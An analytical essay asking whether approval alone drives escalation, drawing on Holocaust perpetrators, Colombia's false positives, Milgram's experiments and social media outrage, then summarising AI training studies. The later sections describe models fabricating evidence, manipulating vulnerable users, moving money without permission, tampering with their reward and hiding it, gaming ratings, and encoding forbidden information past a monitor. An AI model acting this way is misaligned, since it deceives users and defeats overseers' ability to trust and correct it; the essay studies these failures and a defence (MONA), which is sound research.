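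One of Goldhagen's most telling cases is a march of prisoners from the Helmbrechts camp in April 1945. A courier brought an order from Himmler to stop killing Jews, but the guards kept killing them even though they no longer had approval from above. Goldhagen reads this as conviction. It could also have been habit, or the guards may have doubted that Himmler's order still mattered in a collapsing state.

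Browning replied that an upbringing in German antisemitism could not fully explain the killings. Battalion 101 included 14 men from Luxembourg, and the limited evidence suggests that they behaved much like the others. Most specialists rejected Goldhagen's single-cause explanation, though many later studies have given ideology more weight than Browning did in 1992.

This dispute matters for AI because conviction is not one of the four stakes. A believer may gain nothing by killing. If belief kept men killing when fear and profit were absent, then Battalion 101 is not a case of escalation without motives, and an optimist can add belief to the list of things that AI subordinates lack.

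### Careers

Economists have a theory of how ambition could drive such a system. In *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited*, Breton and Wintrobe (1986) described the Nazi bureaucracy as a collection of competing agencies. *The bureaucracy of murder* (2004), which adds evidence to their argument, summarizes the mechanism as trading "informal services" for "informal payments" over time. A subordinate does more than his duties require, and his superior returns the favor later. No contract covers the deal, so each side has to trust the other.

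Nazi defendants pleaded "superior orders" at their trials. According to Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), judges, lawyers and reporters struggled with the defendants' subordinate status because they all reasoned from the same theory of bureaucracy. If officials were competing to offer services, as the model holds, rather than passively carrying out commands, the plea loses its force. Kershaw's example of such an official is Adolf Eichmann, who rose from a menial post to manager of the "Final Solution".

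In this model, officials value approval because their superior will later reward it with promotion, money or power. An AI worker can't collect those rewards, so if this is why officials responded to approval, the model supports the optimist's view. But the model assumes that officials want these rewards, so it can't show whether they would have competed for praise that led to nothing.

Heinz Buchmann, a reserve lieutenant in the battalion Browning studied, refused to take part in shooting civilians and eventually got a transfer home. His family owned a lumber business in Hamburg, and he later explained that promotion had not mattered much to him because he had a prosperous business to return to. The company commanders, by contrast, were young career policemen who wanted to get ahead. Buchmann's account of himself is a small piece of evidence, but it is what the career theory would predict.

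After Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, the army increased its rewards for killing guerrillas. The rewards included money, leave, medals, promotions and congratulations from superiors. Soldiers and officers murdered civilians, placed weapons on the bodies and reported them as enemies killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". The UN's human rights commissioner said there may have been as many as 5,000 victims.

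A secret army directive of 2005 also contained something like Willikens's promise of later confirmation. An operation could earn a reward without a superior's advance authorization, and intelligence produced afterward could justify the killing.

*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) used officers' ranks to measure the effect of ambition. The Colombian army had grown so fast that it ran short of generals and put colonels in charge of many brigades. Colonels had a stronger career incentive than generals, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. The study compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using data on killings from a Jesuit research center.

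| Average per municipality and year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 (rewards in force) | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive incidents | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Incidents in which the army killed actual rebels | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Share of brigades under colonels | 11% | 22% | 44% |

False positives became about thirteen times as frequent while the rewards were in force. They rose slightly more where colonels were in command. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that there would have been 6–7% fewer if generals had led every brigade, and about 10% fewer if every municipality's courts had been as good as the best. They do not present these estimates as causal, and they point out that the comparison leaves out any effect the rewards had on all brigades alike, which may have been far more important.

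In 2008 the press reported that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government changed the reward rules, removed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors. False positives almost stopped, even though colonels soon commanded twice as large a share of the brigades as before. Those colonels presumably still wanted to become generals, but different conduct now led to promotion and the risk of prison was higher. The figures don't show how much each change contributed.

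One brigade's history shows how a commander could give or withdraw approval. A colonel who confessed to 57 false positives said that his commander wanted their brigade to top the army's list for rebels killed, set targets, and removed people who missed them. Then a general took over the brigade, investigated the numbers, and dismissed the colonel, who later confessed. Reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60.

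Colombia is better evidence of spread than of escalation. The average number of deaths per incident fell from about 2.2 before the rewards to 1.6 while they were in force, so the murders became much more common without becoming larger. But local courts deteriorated, relative to those elsewhere, in places where colonels led more of the brigades, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite cases of officers who corrupted or obstructed judges. Ambitious officers were weakening the courts, the anchor that might have stopped them. The simple model of the loop doesn't allow for this because it treats the anchor's pull as fixed.

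The evidence on careers in the Great Leap Forward is weaker. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. They reported that excess grain procurement was about 3% higher under the alternates, with about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They wrote that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

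Twelve years later, the American Political Science Review's editors published an *Expression of Concern* (2023), warning that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are no longer available. They referred readers to two papers from 2014. One, by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, turns Kung and Chen's title into a question and considers political loyalty alongside career incentives as a possible source of the radicalism.

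The other paper, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), is by Kung, who also co-wrote the original study. It compares leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. These leaders should be alike in most ways except status, so a jump in grain procurement at the line would point to status as the cause. Kung found a gap there three times as large as the one between all full and all alternate members. However, China has fewer than thirty provinces, so the result must depend on a few men.

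Shortly before the Leap, Mao made some odd promotions, raising several radical but low-ranking full members. Kung suggests he may have done this to show the others what kind of conduct would be rewarded. That would be indirect approval feedback, since officials would learn from a colleague's reward. Career incentives probably did push some Chinese officials further, but the 2011 figures should not count as evidence in the argument. Frightened and ambitious officials would also have sent in the same inflated harvest reports, so we can't infer motive from the reports.

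### Plunder

In *Hitler's Beneficiaries*, published in German in 2005, the German historian Götz Aly argued that the Nazi regime bought ordinary Germans' loyalty with wealth taken from Jews and from occupied countries. Soldiers sent home parcels of food and clothing, and families with modest incomes paid little in extra taxes. Aly estimated that about two thirds of the revenue for the war came from foreigners and from Jews. The economic historian Adam Tooze objected that Aly had left out the money the state borrowed from Germans. Tooze argued that Germans themselves paid for most of the war once that borrowing is included.

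Even if Aly's figures were right, they would better explain why the public went along than why officials kept going further. Robbery also runs out once victims have nothing left to steal except their labor. In late 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked Berlin whether he should have all the Jews there killed regardless of economic needs, such as the army's need for skilled workers. Material interest was a reason for restraint in that instance, but the ministry in charge replied that economic considerations should play no part.

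### The charge that Mommsen left out belief

Critics of Mommsen complained that he, too, had neglected belief. In the 1970s and 1980s the German historians Karl Dietrich Bracher and Klaus Hildebrand accused functionalists of playing down Nazism. If agencies radicalized one another, it seems that nobody in particular decided on murder and that Hitler's ideas mattered little.

Mommsen answered the related complaint that such explanations excuse the criminals by saying that the focus on Hitler excused more of them. In his 1983 essay *The Realization of the Unthinkable*, he argued that blaming one man and his fanatics excuses the ministries, the army and the professions, whose members took part in large numbers. He did not deny that antisemitism mattered. But Hitler had been ranting about the Jews for twenty years before the genocide, and Mommsen thought historians still had to explain how the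 ranting became a policy that thousands of officials carried out.

This is convincing about responsibility, since adding more culprits does not acquit any of them, including Greiser, who wrote his own letters. It is less convincing about ideology. A belief that stays the same for twenty years can't explain why persecution sped up in 1938 or 1941, but it can explain the direction the competition took. Rival officials tried to outdo one another in persecution rather than, say, road building because they knew which initiatives Hitler would welcome. Kershaw's account includes both factors, with Hitler's vision setting the direction while his subordinates drove most of the escalation.

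### What history cannot separate

Historians tend to study the organizations that went to extremes. Many other ministries and armies have had ambitious staff and superiors who praised results, and most never came near mass murder. So personal stakes and approval together are not enough to cause runaway escalation. Kershaw stresses the collapse of orderly government in Germany, and Acemoglu and colleagues stress weak courts in Colombia, which suggests that escalation depends a good deal on the strength of institutional checks.

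No single one of the four stakes was necessary. Men who had no punishment to fear shot civilians at Józefów, and Berlin told Lohse to ignore the economic cost. But in each case where one stake was missing, others were present, so an optimist can still argue that escalation needs at least one of them and that it hardly matters which.

Approval is hard to isolate because it usually brings other personal benefits. A Colombian soldier whose colonel congratulated him could expect time off, and a Chinese official whom Mao praised could feel safer from the next purge. To find out what approval does by itself, a historian would need a case in which superiors approved of increasingly extreme acts and their approval brought no other benefit.

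Reserve Police Battalion 101 is probably the closest historical case to escalation driven by approval alone. Most of its men were reservists with no police career to advance, and they could refuse without serious punishment. Yet they had lived for nine years under a government that taught contempt for Jews, and they had to keep living beside the comrades who had seen whether they refused. For a person, keeping the good opinion of such comrades is itself a personal stake. The historical record can therefore show that no single stake was necessary, but not that approval alone was enough.

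## Human experiments in which approval was almost the only reward

Laboratory experiments can separate motives that are mixed together in historical cases. An experimenter can pay volunteers in advance, let them leave whenever they like, and see how far they will go to satisfy a stranger who has no power over them.

### Milgram's ladder of shocks

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 in which approval was almost the only reward. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), his first report, describes 40 men who had answered advertisements for a study of memory. Each got $4.50 to keep "no matter what happened" once he arrived. Another 43 people, all Yale undergraduates, took part without pay and behaved much the same, so the pay can't explain much of the men's behavior.

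Each volunteer played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" in the next room on word pairs. The learner was an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. The teacher had a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The experimenter told the teacher to move up one switch after every wrong answer, and the learner gave about three wrong answers for each right one. The learner received no real shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent, which the experimenter told the teacher to treat as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". A teacher who still refused could stop.

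Of the 40 men, 26 went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1% to reach the end. Continuing would not advance the men's careers, and they had no punishment to fear for stopping. Few seem to have enjoyed it either, since many sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh.

However, the experimenter had designed every step. In terms of the simple model of the loop, he fixed each proposal at 15 volts above the last, and his own standard never drifted because he had wanted 450 volts from the start. The result shows that people will go to an extreme without the usual stakes if somebody else sets the steps, but not that they would set those steps themselves.

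### When nobody ordered the next step

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, some of which gave the teacher more freedom. *Meta-Milgram* (Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the results, using Milgram's archive at Yale. In the 21 versions where obeying meant going to 450 volts, 43.6% of 740 people did so. The rates for individual versions ranged from 3% to 93%.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
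|---|---|---|
| Another person works the switches | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Standard version, learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 | 20% |
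| Two fellow teachers keep proposing higher shocks, without orders | 7 of 40 | 18% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 3% |

The last row supports the optimist's view. When teachers could choose any shock level, only one in forty chose the highest. Like Kershaw's officials, these teachers acted without orders, but they had no reason to think that stronger shocks would please anyone, whereas the officials knew which direction their leader favored.

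The teachers' own reluctance probably held them back as well. They stopped sooner when they had to touch the victim or knew him, and went much further when someone else worked the switches. An AI agent without that reluctance might choose higher levels, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than it first seems.

The version with two fellow teachers comes closest to Mommsen's rivals. The volunteer and the other two each proposed a shock level and the lowest was used, so the volunteer could hold the level down at any time. The other two, who were working for Milgram, always went first and proposed an increase. Seven of the forty volunteers followed them to 450 volts, compared with one of the forty who chose the level alone. This suggests rivals can lead people to escalate without orders, although with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

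Dissent had a stronger effect. When two colleagues refused, only 4 of 40 people reached the highest shock level, and disagreement between experimenters had a similar result. The rank of the person giving instructions seems to have mattered less. When the experimenter left and put a fellow volunteer in charge of the shock levels, 11 of 20 people went to the highest level. When the fellow volunteer could only make suggestions, 4 of 20 did.

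### Obedience or a shared cause

Milgram thought his subjects had handed their judgment over to an authority. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Alexander Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue instead that people continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific project and thought it worthwhile. They cite how teachers responded to the experimenter's four replies. Teachers tended to go on when he said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said that they had no choice.

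That comparison is flawed because only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth reply. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, therefore tested the replies in a separate experiment, in which volunteers had to pick negative words for increasingly pleasant groups of people. Appeals to science kept volunteers going, while replies that sounded like orders made them more likely to quit. Later support has been mixed. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022), volunteers who were told that their unpleasant task would advance neuroscience went further than those told it would advance social science in two studies, but not in a third.

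Reicher, Haslam and Smith drew the parallel with Nazi officials deliberately. Their paper *Working Toward the Experimenter* adapts Kershaw's title and describes Milgram's subjects as people who pursued what they took to be their leader's goals. Milgram also gave his subjects something like the later confirmation Willikens described, praising them afterward for their service to science. One wrote back that he was "happy to have been of service" and urged Milgram to continue. Haslam and Reicher take such replies to mean that the praise made people readier to support more such experiments, though supporting an experiment is easier than pressing the switches again.

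If they are right, Milgram's subjects acted partly out of belief in a cause, as Goldhagen thought the German policemen did.

Recordings of the sessions cast some doubt on how much the subjects cared about the science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of them. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. People who went to 450 volts skipped or spoiled at least one of these steps in 48.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually quit, counting only the period before they stopped. If the subjects had been committed to the science, they would presumably have done the memory test properly.

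The teachers' most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming. The learner could not have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another, stronger shock. Nobody had told the teachers to do this, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence worked as approval. Reading over the screams was the closest teachers came to showing initiative in the standard experiment, but it may have been panic, since a recording can't show why someone rushed.

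The Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 left more room for invention than a switch does. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. He gave the guards no direct orders but told them they could create boredom, some fear and a sense of powerlessness in the prisoners. Some guards found inventive ways to act on this vague guidance, and Zimbardo had to stop the experiment after six days. When Haslam and Reicher ran a similar study without taking a leading role themselves, the volunteers did not automatically act out their assigned roles. The contrast suggests that a superior's hints matter, but it rests on two groups of volunteers, and some of the Stanford guards may simply have enjoyed their power.

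### Whether they thought the shocks were real

Pressing the switches in Milgram's experiments was extreme behavior only if the teacher believed the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all his subjects did. On average, they rated the pain of the last few shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Niemi, Machery and Doris reanalyzed his data for *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, in Scientific American, and found that obedient and defiant subjects reported very similar levels of belief.

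An unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, suggests the opposite. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were real stopped earlier on average than people who had doubts, according to *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*. Interviews held straight after the sessions also suggest some doubt. The Psychologist reports that Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 of these interviews, about half with people who had gone to the end. Of these obedient subjects, 72% said they had thought the learner was not really being harmed, and just under 60% said they had been following instructions.

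Some of these people may have thought that the shocks hurt but that Yale would not let a man come to serious harm. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, read the interviews as evidence of trust in the experimenter. On that reading, the teachers relied on him to stop things if they went too far, when he was the one urging them to give stronger shocks.

More recent experiments have used real shocks. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar writes that only 27 of the about 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed her orders. Disbelief in the shocks is therefore unlikely to explain all the obedience Milgram found, even if it inflated his figures.

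### Likes and outrage

Unlike Milgram's teachers, social media users have no authority telling them what to do next, but their audience shows approval through likes and shares. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examined whether this approval makes people express more outrage.

The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Half had tweeted about the bitter Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about an airline passenger being forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. A program trained on 26,000 labeled examples then classified each tweet as expressing outrage or not, with 75% accuracy.

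Users whose outraged tweets got more likes and shares tended to post more outrage the next day they tweeted. When likes and shares for outrage doubled, outrage rose by 2–3%. This estimate controls for how much each person tweeted, their number of followers, how much outrage they had posted in the past week and how well their other tweets had done. The effect is small, but Brady and colleagues argue that it could add up over time and across a large network.

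The Twitter data can't prove that likes caused the outrage, so the team also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 political tweets from a simulated network. Three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage for half the participants, and none did for the other half. Each participant then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, and saw how many likes each post got.

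In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes for everyone. People who had seen the neutral feed chose outrage about 37% of the time at first, and their odds of choosing it rose by about 10% with each trial. If that rate stayed constant, they would be choosing outrage roughly 90% of the time by the end. People who had seen the outraged feed favored outrage by odds of about five to one before they had received any likes. Their odds rose by only 4% per trial, perhaps because they had less left to learn.

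In the second experiment, people received likes for tweets that matched the style of their feed. When the audience preferred neutral tweets, likes made people more neutral, at least as effectively as likes for outrage made people more outraged.

The participants did have a small material stake, because more likes could earn them a cash bonus. Twitter users had no such bonus, but some, such as journalists and public figures, may profit from attention in other ways. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) provides separate evidence that people respond to likes. It analyzed four large online datasets and found that models first built to explain how animals learn from rewards also fit the way people posted. In an additional experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how quickly people posted.

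These results show that approval changes behavior, but none of them amounts to runaway escalation, which also requires the approver's standard to drift. In the experiments, the audience's taste stayed fixed. Brady and colleagues counted outraged tweets but did not measure how extreme they were, so a user's count could double without any tweet being harsher than before.

*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), a later study by Brady, Luo and colleagues, suggests how that might happen. The researchers asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing particular tweets, and asked other people to judge the outrage in the same tweets. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. A newcomer who tried to match the perceived level would therefore overshoot the real one, and the next newcomer might overshoot that. The study measured only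 the misperception, so this escalation is a prediction.

### Discussion alone can move a group

Some groups become more extreme without likes or orders. After a discussion, a group tends to hold a stronger version of the view that most members already favored, which psychologists call group polarization. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on collective decisions, groups that lean toward risk take more risks after discussion, and cautious groups become more cautious. Jurors move toward harsher or more lenient verdicts, depending on where the majority began. Panels of judges also take more extreme courses of action than their members' initial views would suggest.

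This can happen even if nobody is seeking approval. Suppose three jurors each have a different reason to convict. Once they share their reasons, each has three and may reasonably feel more certain. Another explanation is that unsure people look to others for cues. *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* suggests a third, that members with extreme views get more attention in the discussion.

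Group polarization is therefore good evidence that a standard can move without personal stakes. A committee that leans toward approving bold work could leave a meeting ready to approve bolder work. But a single discussion is only one round, and a group that kept meeting would eventually run out of new arguments.

### Wanting to be liked

Milgram removed most material rewards and punishments, but his subjects still cared what the experimenter thought of them. Psychologists call this normative social influence, which Macmillan's textbook chapter *How Others Influence Our Behavior* traces to "our desire to gain the approval and to avoid the disapproval of others". The chapter uses it to explain Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing others give them. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*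 (2025) mentions a similar explanation of Milgram's results, that people avoid openly defying an authority because they expect others to dislike them for it.

Even a stranger's good opinion can be a personal stake. Milgram's results fit this idea, because far fewer participants gave the maximum shock when the experimenter was out of the room and could not watch them refuse. Participants may also have felt less attached to his project in his absence, but both explanations depend on their relationship with him.

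An optimist can therefore say that these experiments never removed personal stakes completely. They removed money, fear and cruelty as motives but left the wish to be liked, which Browning thought had kept many of the German policemen shooting. Like the historical cases, they are evidence against the claim that escalation needs career incentives or plunder, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it needs some personal motive.

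The Twitter data contain one hint that behavior can outlast the approval that shaped it. Users with longer histories on the site responded less to recent likes, and so did users in politically extreme networks, where outrage was most common. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users may already have learned what their audience rewards, or absorbed the norms of their network. If so, people might need the wish to be liked only while they are forming the habit. However, these users were still receiving likes, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) describes online outrage as partly a way to signal status, so they may have had continuing reasons to post it. A proper test would have to stop the likes altogether and measure how long the outrage lasted.

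## Experiments on single AI systems rewarded by approval

Human volunteers already want to be liked when they enter an experiment. Researchers who train a language model choose what to reward, so they can reward the model for gaining approval without attaching money, rank or comradeship to that approval. However, earlier training may have left the model with a general tendency to please graders.

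### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience. In the sales task, the model read a description of a real product and wrote two pitches for it. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that pitch. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

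They repeated this with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for falsehoods and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Share of messages with each harm, before and after |
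|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging unsafe behavior: 1.6% → 1.9% |
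| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging unsafe behavior: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harms became more common, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, is an increase from 17 false posts out of 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deception that appear together in the paper's abstract come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deception rose by only 5.7%.

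When El and Zou showed human raters pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, the raters also preferred the trained version, in 520 of 925 cases. The harms depended more on the audience than the gain in appeal did. When customers and voters were described by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation stayed level on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

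One trained model advertised a watch case as "silicone", which the product description did not mention. The customers saw only the pitches, so they could not catch this. El and Zou counted how many messages contained such claims but did not measure whether the claims got worse, and they trained each model in a single pass. The study therefore covers about one turn of an escalation loop and shows that approval alone can push a model in a harmful direction.

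### Longer training

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) followed a similar process for longer in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and was given a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. After each turn the juror gave a probability of conviction, and the prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for the total rise in that probability. Because the evidence was fixed, a judge model could count the claims the prosecutor invented.

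One type of juror was stubborn, starting at a probability of 10%. Before training, the two main versions of the prosecutor raised this by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, out of a possible 90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The smaller version invented evidence in nearly every trial with a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials when it trained against a neutral one, so it fabricated more when its approver was harder to please.

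The inventions also seem to have become more blatant. Wei and colleagues collected false claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked a single version of the model whether each was true. It judged fewer of the later claims to be true. This is one of the few signs in such experiments that later acts were worse as well as more numerous. But some of the inventions may have been errors rather than lies, because training also made the model worse at recognizing false claims.

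Rules in the prompt and examples of honest argument reduced the forbidden tactics at first, but the effect faded as training continued. The model sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in its written reasoning and then used them anyway. A penalty for each forbidden tactic worked better and cut their number by more than half, but the trained models were less persuasive than they would have been without it. When Wei and colleagues instead trained the model to detect false claims, it did so almost perfectly but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

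In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model talk with simulated users who gave it a thumbs up or down. They updated the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times, each time with the new version. In one setting, the users wanted support for habits such as drug abuse and rewarded the model for giving it. The model had already been through safety training and almost never gave such answers at first. It began to give them within a few rounds, and Williams and colleagues report that they grew increasingly extreme.

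When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with the rest. An inspector who sampled conversations at random could easily miss the problem. The researchers invented the users who rewarded harm, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real users would.

### Feedback loops within a context

In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues studied feedback that changes a model's context but not its weights. In each round, an agent saw its earlier Twitter posts and tried to write a more engaging one. Over successive rounds, automatic scorers rated the posts as more engaging but also more toxic, though nobody had asked for toxicity.

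In another of their examples, an agent had to pay a bill from an account that held too little money. An error message, which was also feedback, led the agent to move money from a different account without the user's permission.

The Twitter experiment nearly fits the definition of escalation, because each round began from earlier posts and the toxicity score measured degree rather than frequency. In the simple model of the loop, the approver's standard drifts, but the Twitter agent could write increasingly harsh posts by building on its own last one while the judge's preferences stayed the same. This can continue for as long as harsher posts score better.

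The judge in such a loop can also score the work wrongly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which one model repeatedly revised its text and another scored each version. The scores could keep rising while the true quality fell.

These early demonstrations used older models, but newer ones still respond to bad feedback in a similar way. *COBALT* (2026) gave recent models programming tasks with some faulty tests. The models could not alter the tests, and in many cases they changed their programs to pass the faulty ones.

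### From flattery to tampering

For *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in stages that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct. They first rewarded it for echoing users' political views, and later for acts such as marking unfinished checklist items as done. In the final test, they gave the model access to the program that computed its reward to see whether it would change that program, which they had never trained it to do.

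The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those cases, it also altered the code that would have exposed the change. A comparison model that had not gone through the earlier stages never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers retrained the first model to stop flattering users, tampering became rarer but did not disappear.

Like Milgram, the experimenters set up a series of increasingly serious steps and urged their subject through them. Unlike Milgram's subjects, the model took the last step without being urged, though very rarely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding small offenses can make a larger one more likely, but weak evidence that a model would create such a series of steps for itself.

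In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on reward hacking, including its growth from simple gaming into tampering, as supporting a "weakly plausible" judgment. The behavior occurred at low rates, and nobody had confirmed that it would emerge under natural conditions.

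Ordinary gaming, at least, is common in later models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 in eight settings, and every model gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. In one setting, a customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the test measured how much more often it left out the link when the customer was angry. An agent that does this is choosing who rates it, which would raise its ratings even if its service got no better.

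The same study compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%, even though it used mostly mathematics and programming problems and several of the test settings involved neither. Telling the models not to exploit a particular flaw, or giving them a way to abandon the task, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

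The customers, jurors and users in these experiments were fixed programs that judged each new case afresh, so they never got used to what they had accepted. The simple model predicts that behavior will shift and then level off with this kind of approver. The results fit this prediction. Williams and colleagues trained until approval stopped rising, and the Old Bailey prosecutor came within four points of the largest possible gain. The experiments therefore can't test for runaway escalation, and few of them compared the severity of each round with that of the one before.

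### Approval that holds a model back

An overseer who looks ahead can use approval to keep a model from gaming its reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind, *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), at Google DeepMind. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early step looks harmless but sets up an undeserved reward later.

MONA gives a step no credit for the rewards that follow it and counts the overseer's opinion instead:

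credit for step t = rₜ + aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, and aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

In the first experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit when the program passed, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, easy tests earned nothing extra. The MONA model's measured scores were lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests, even though both models had received the same kind of feedback.

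In the second experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then use only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded answer. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone without the monitor catching it. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more gloomily than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

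The third was a simple game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data for one version that the agent used this trick in 91.5% of games with ordinary training and in none with MONA. With MONA, it did the task as intended in 99.9% of games.

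The approval worked because it did not depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring each loan summary by how well a frozen copy of the model could use it to make a decision. The coded summaries returned because they helped the copy get the rewarded answer. Colombia's secret directive had a similar weakness, since it let superiors judge an operation by the reported kill instead of the plan.

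It also matters who approves. El and Zou's customers approved of whatever made them want to buy, while a MONA overseer is supposed to approve of steps that serve the developers' purpose. The customers also had less information, since they judged a pitch without seeing the product description. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' simulated travelers rewarded an assistant that falsely said it had booked their tickets because they couldn't see the error. MONA's overseer looks at the step itself. The loan monitor never learned to spot the coded summaries, so the overseer does not have to catch every trick, but it must not reward the advantage that a trick brings later.

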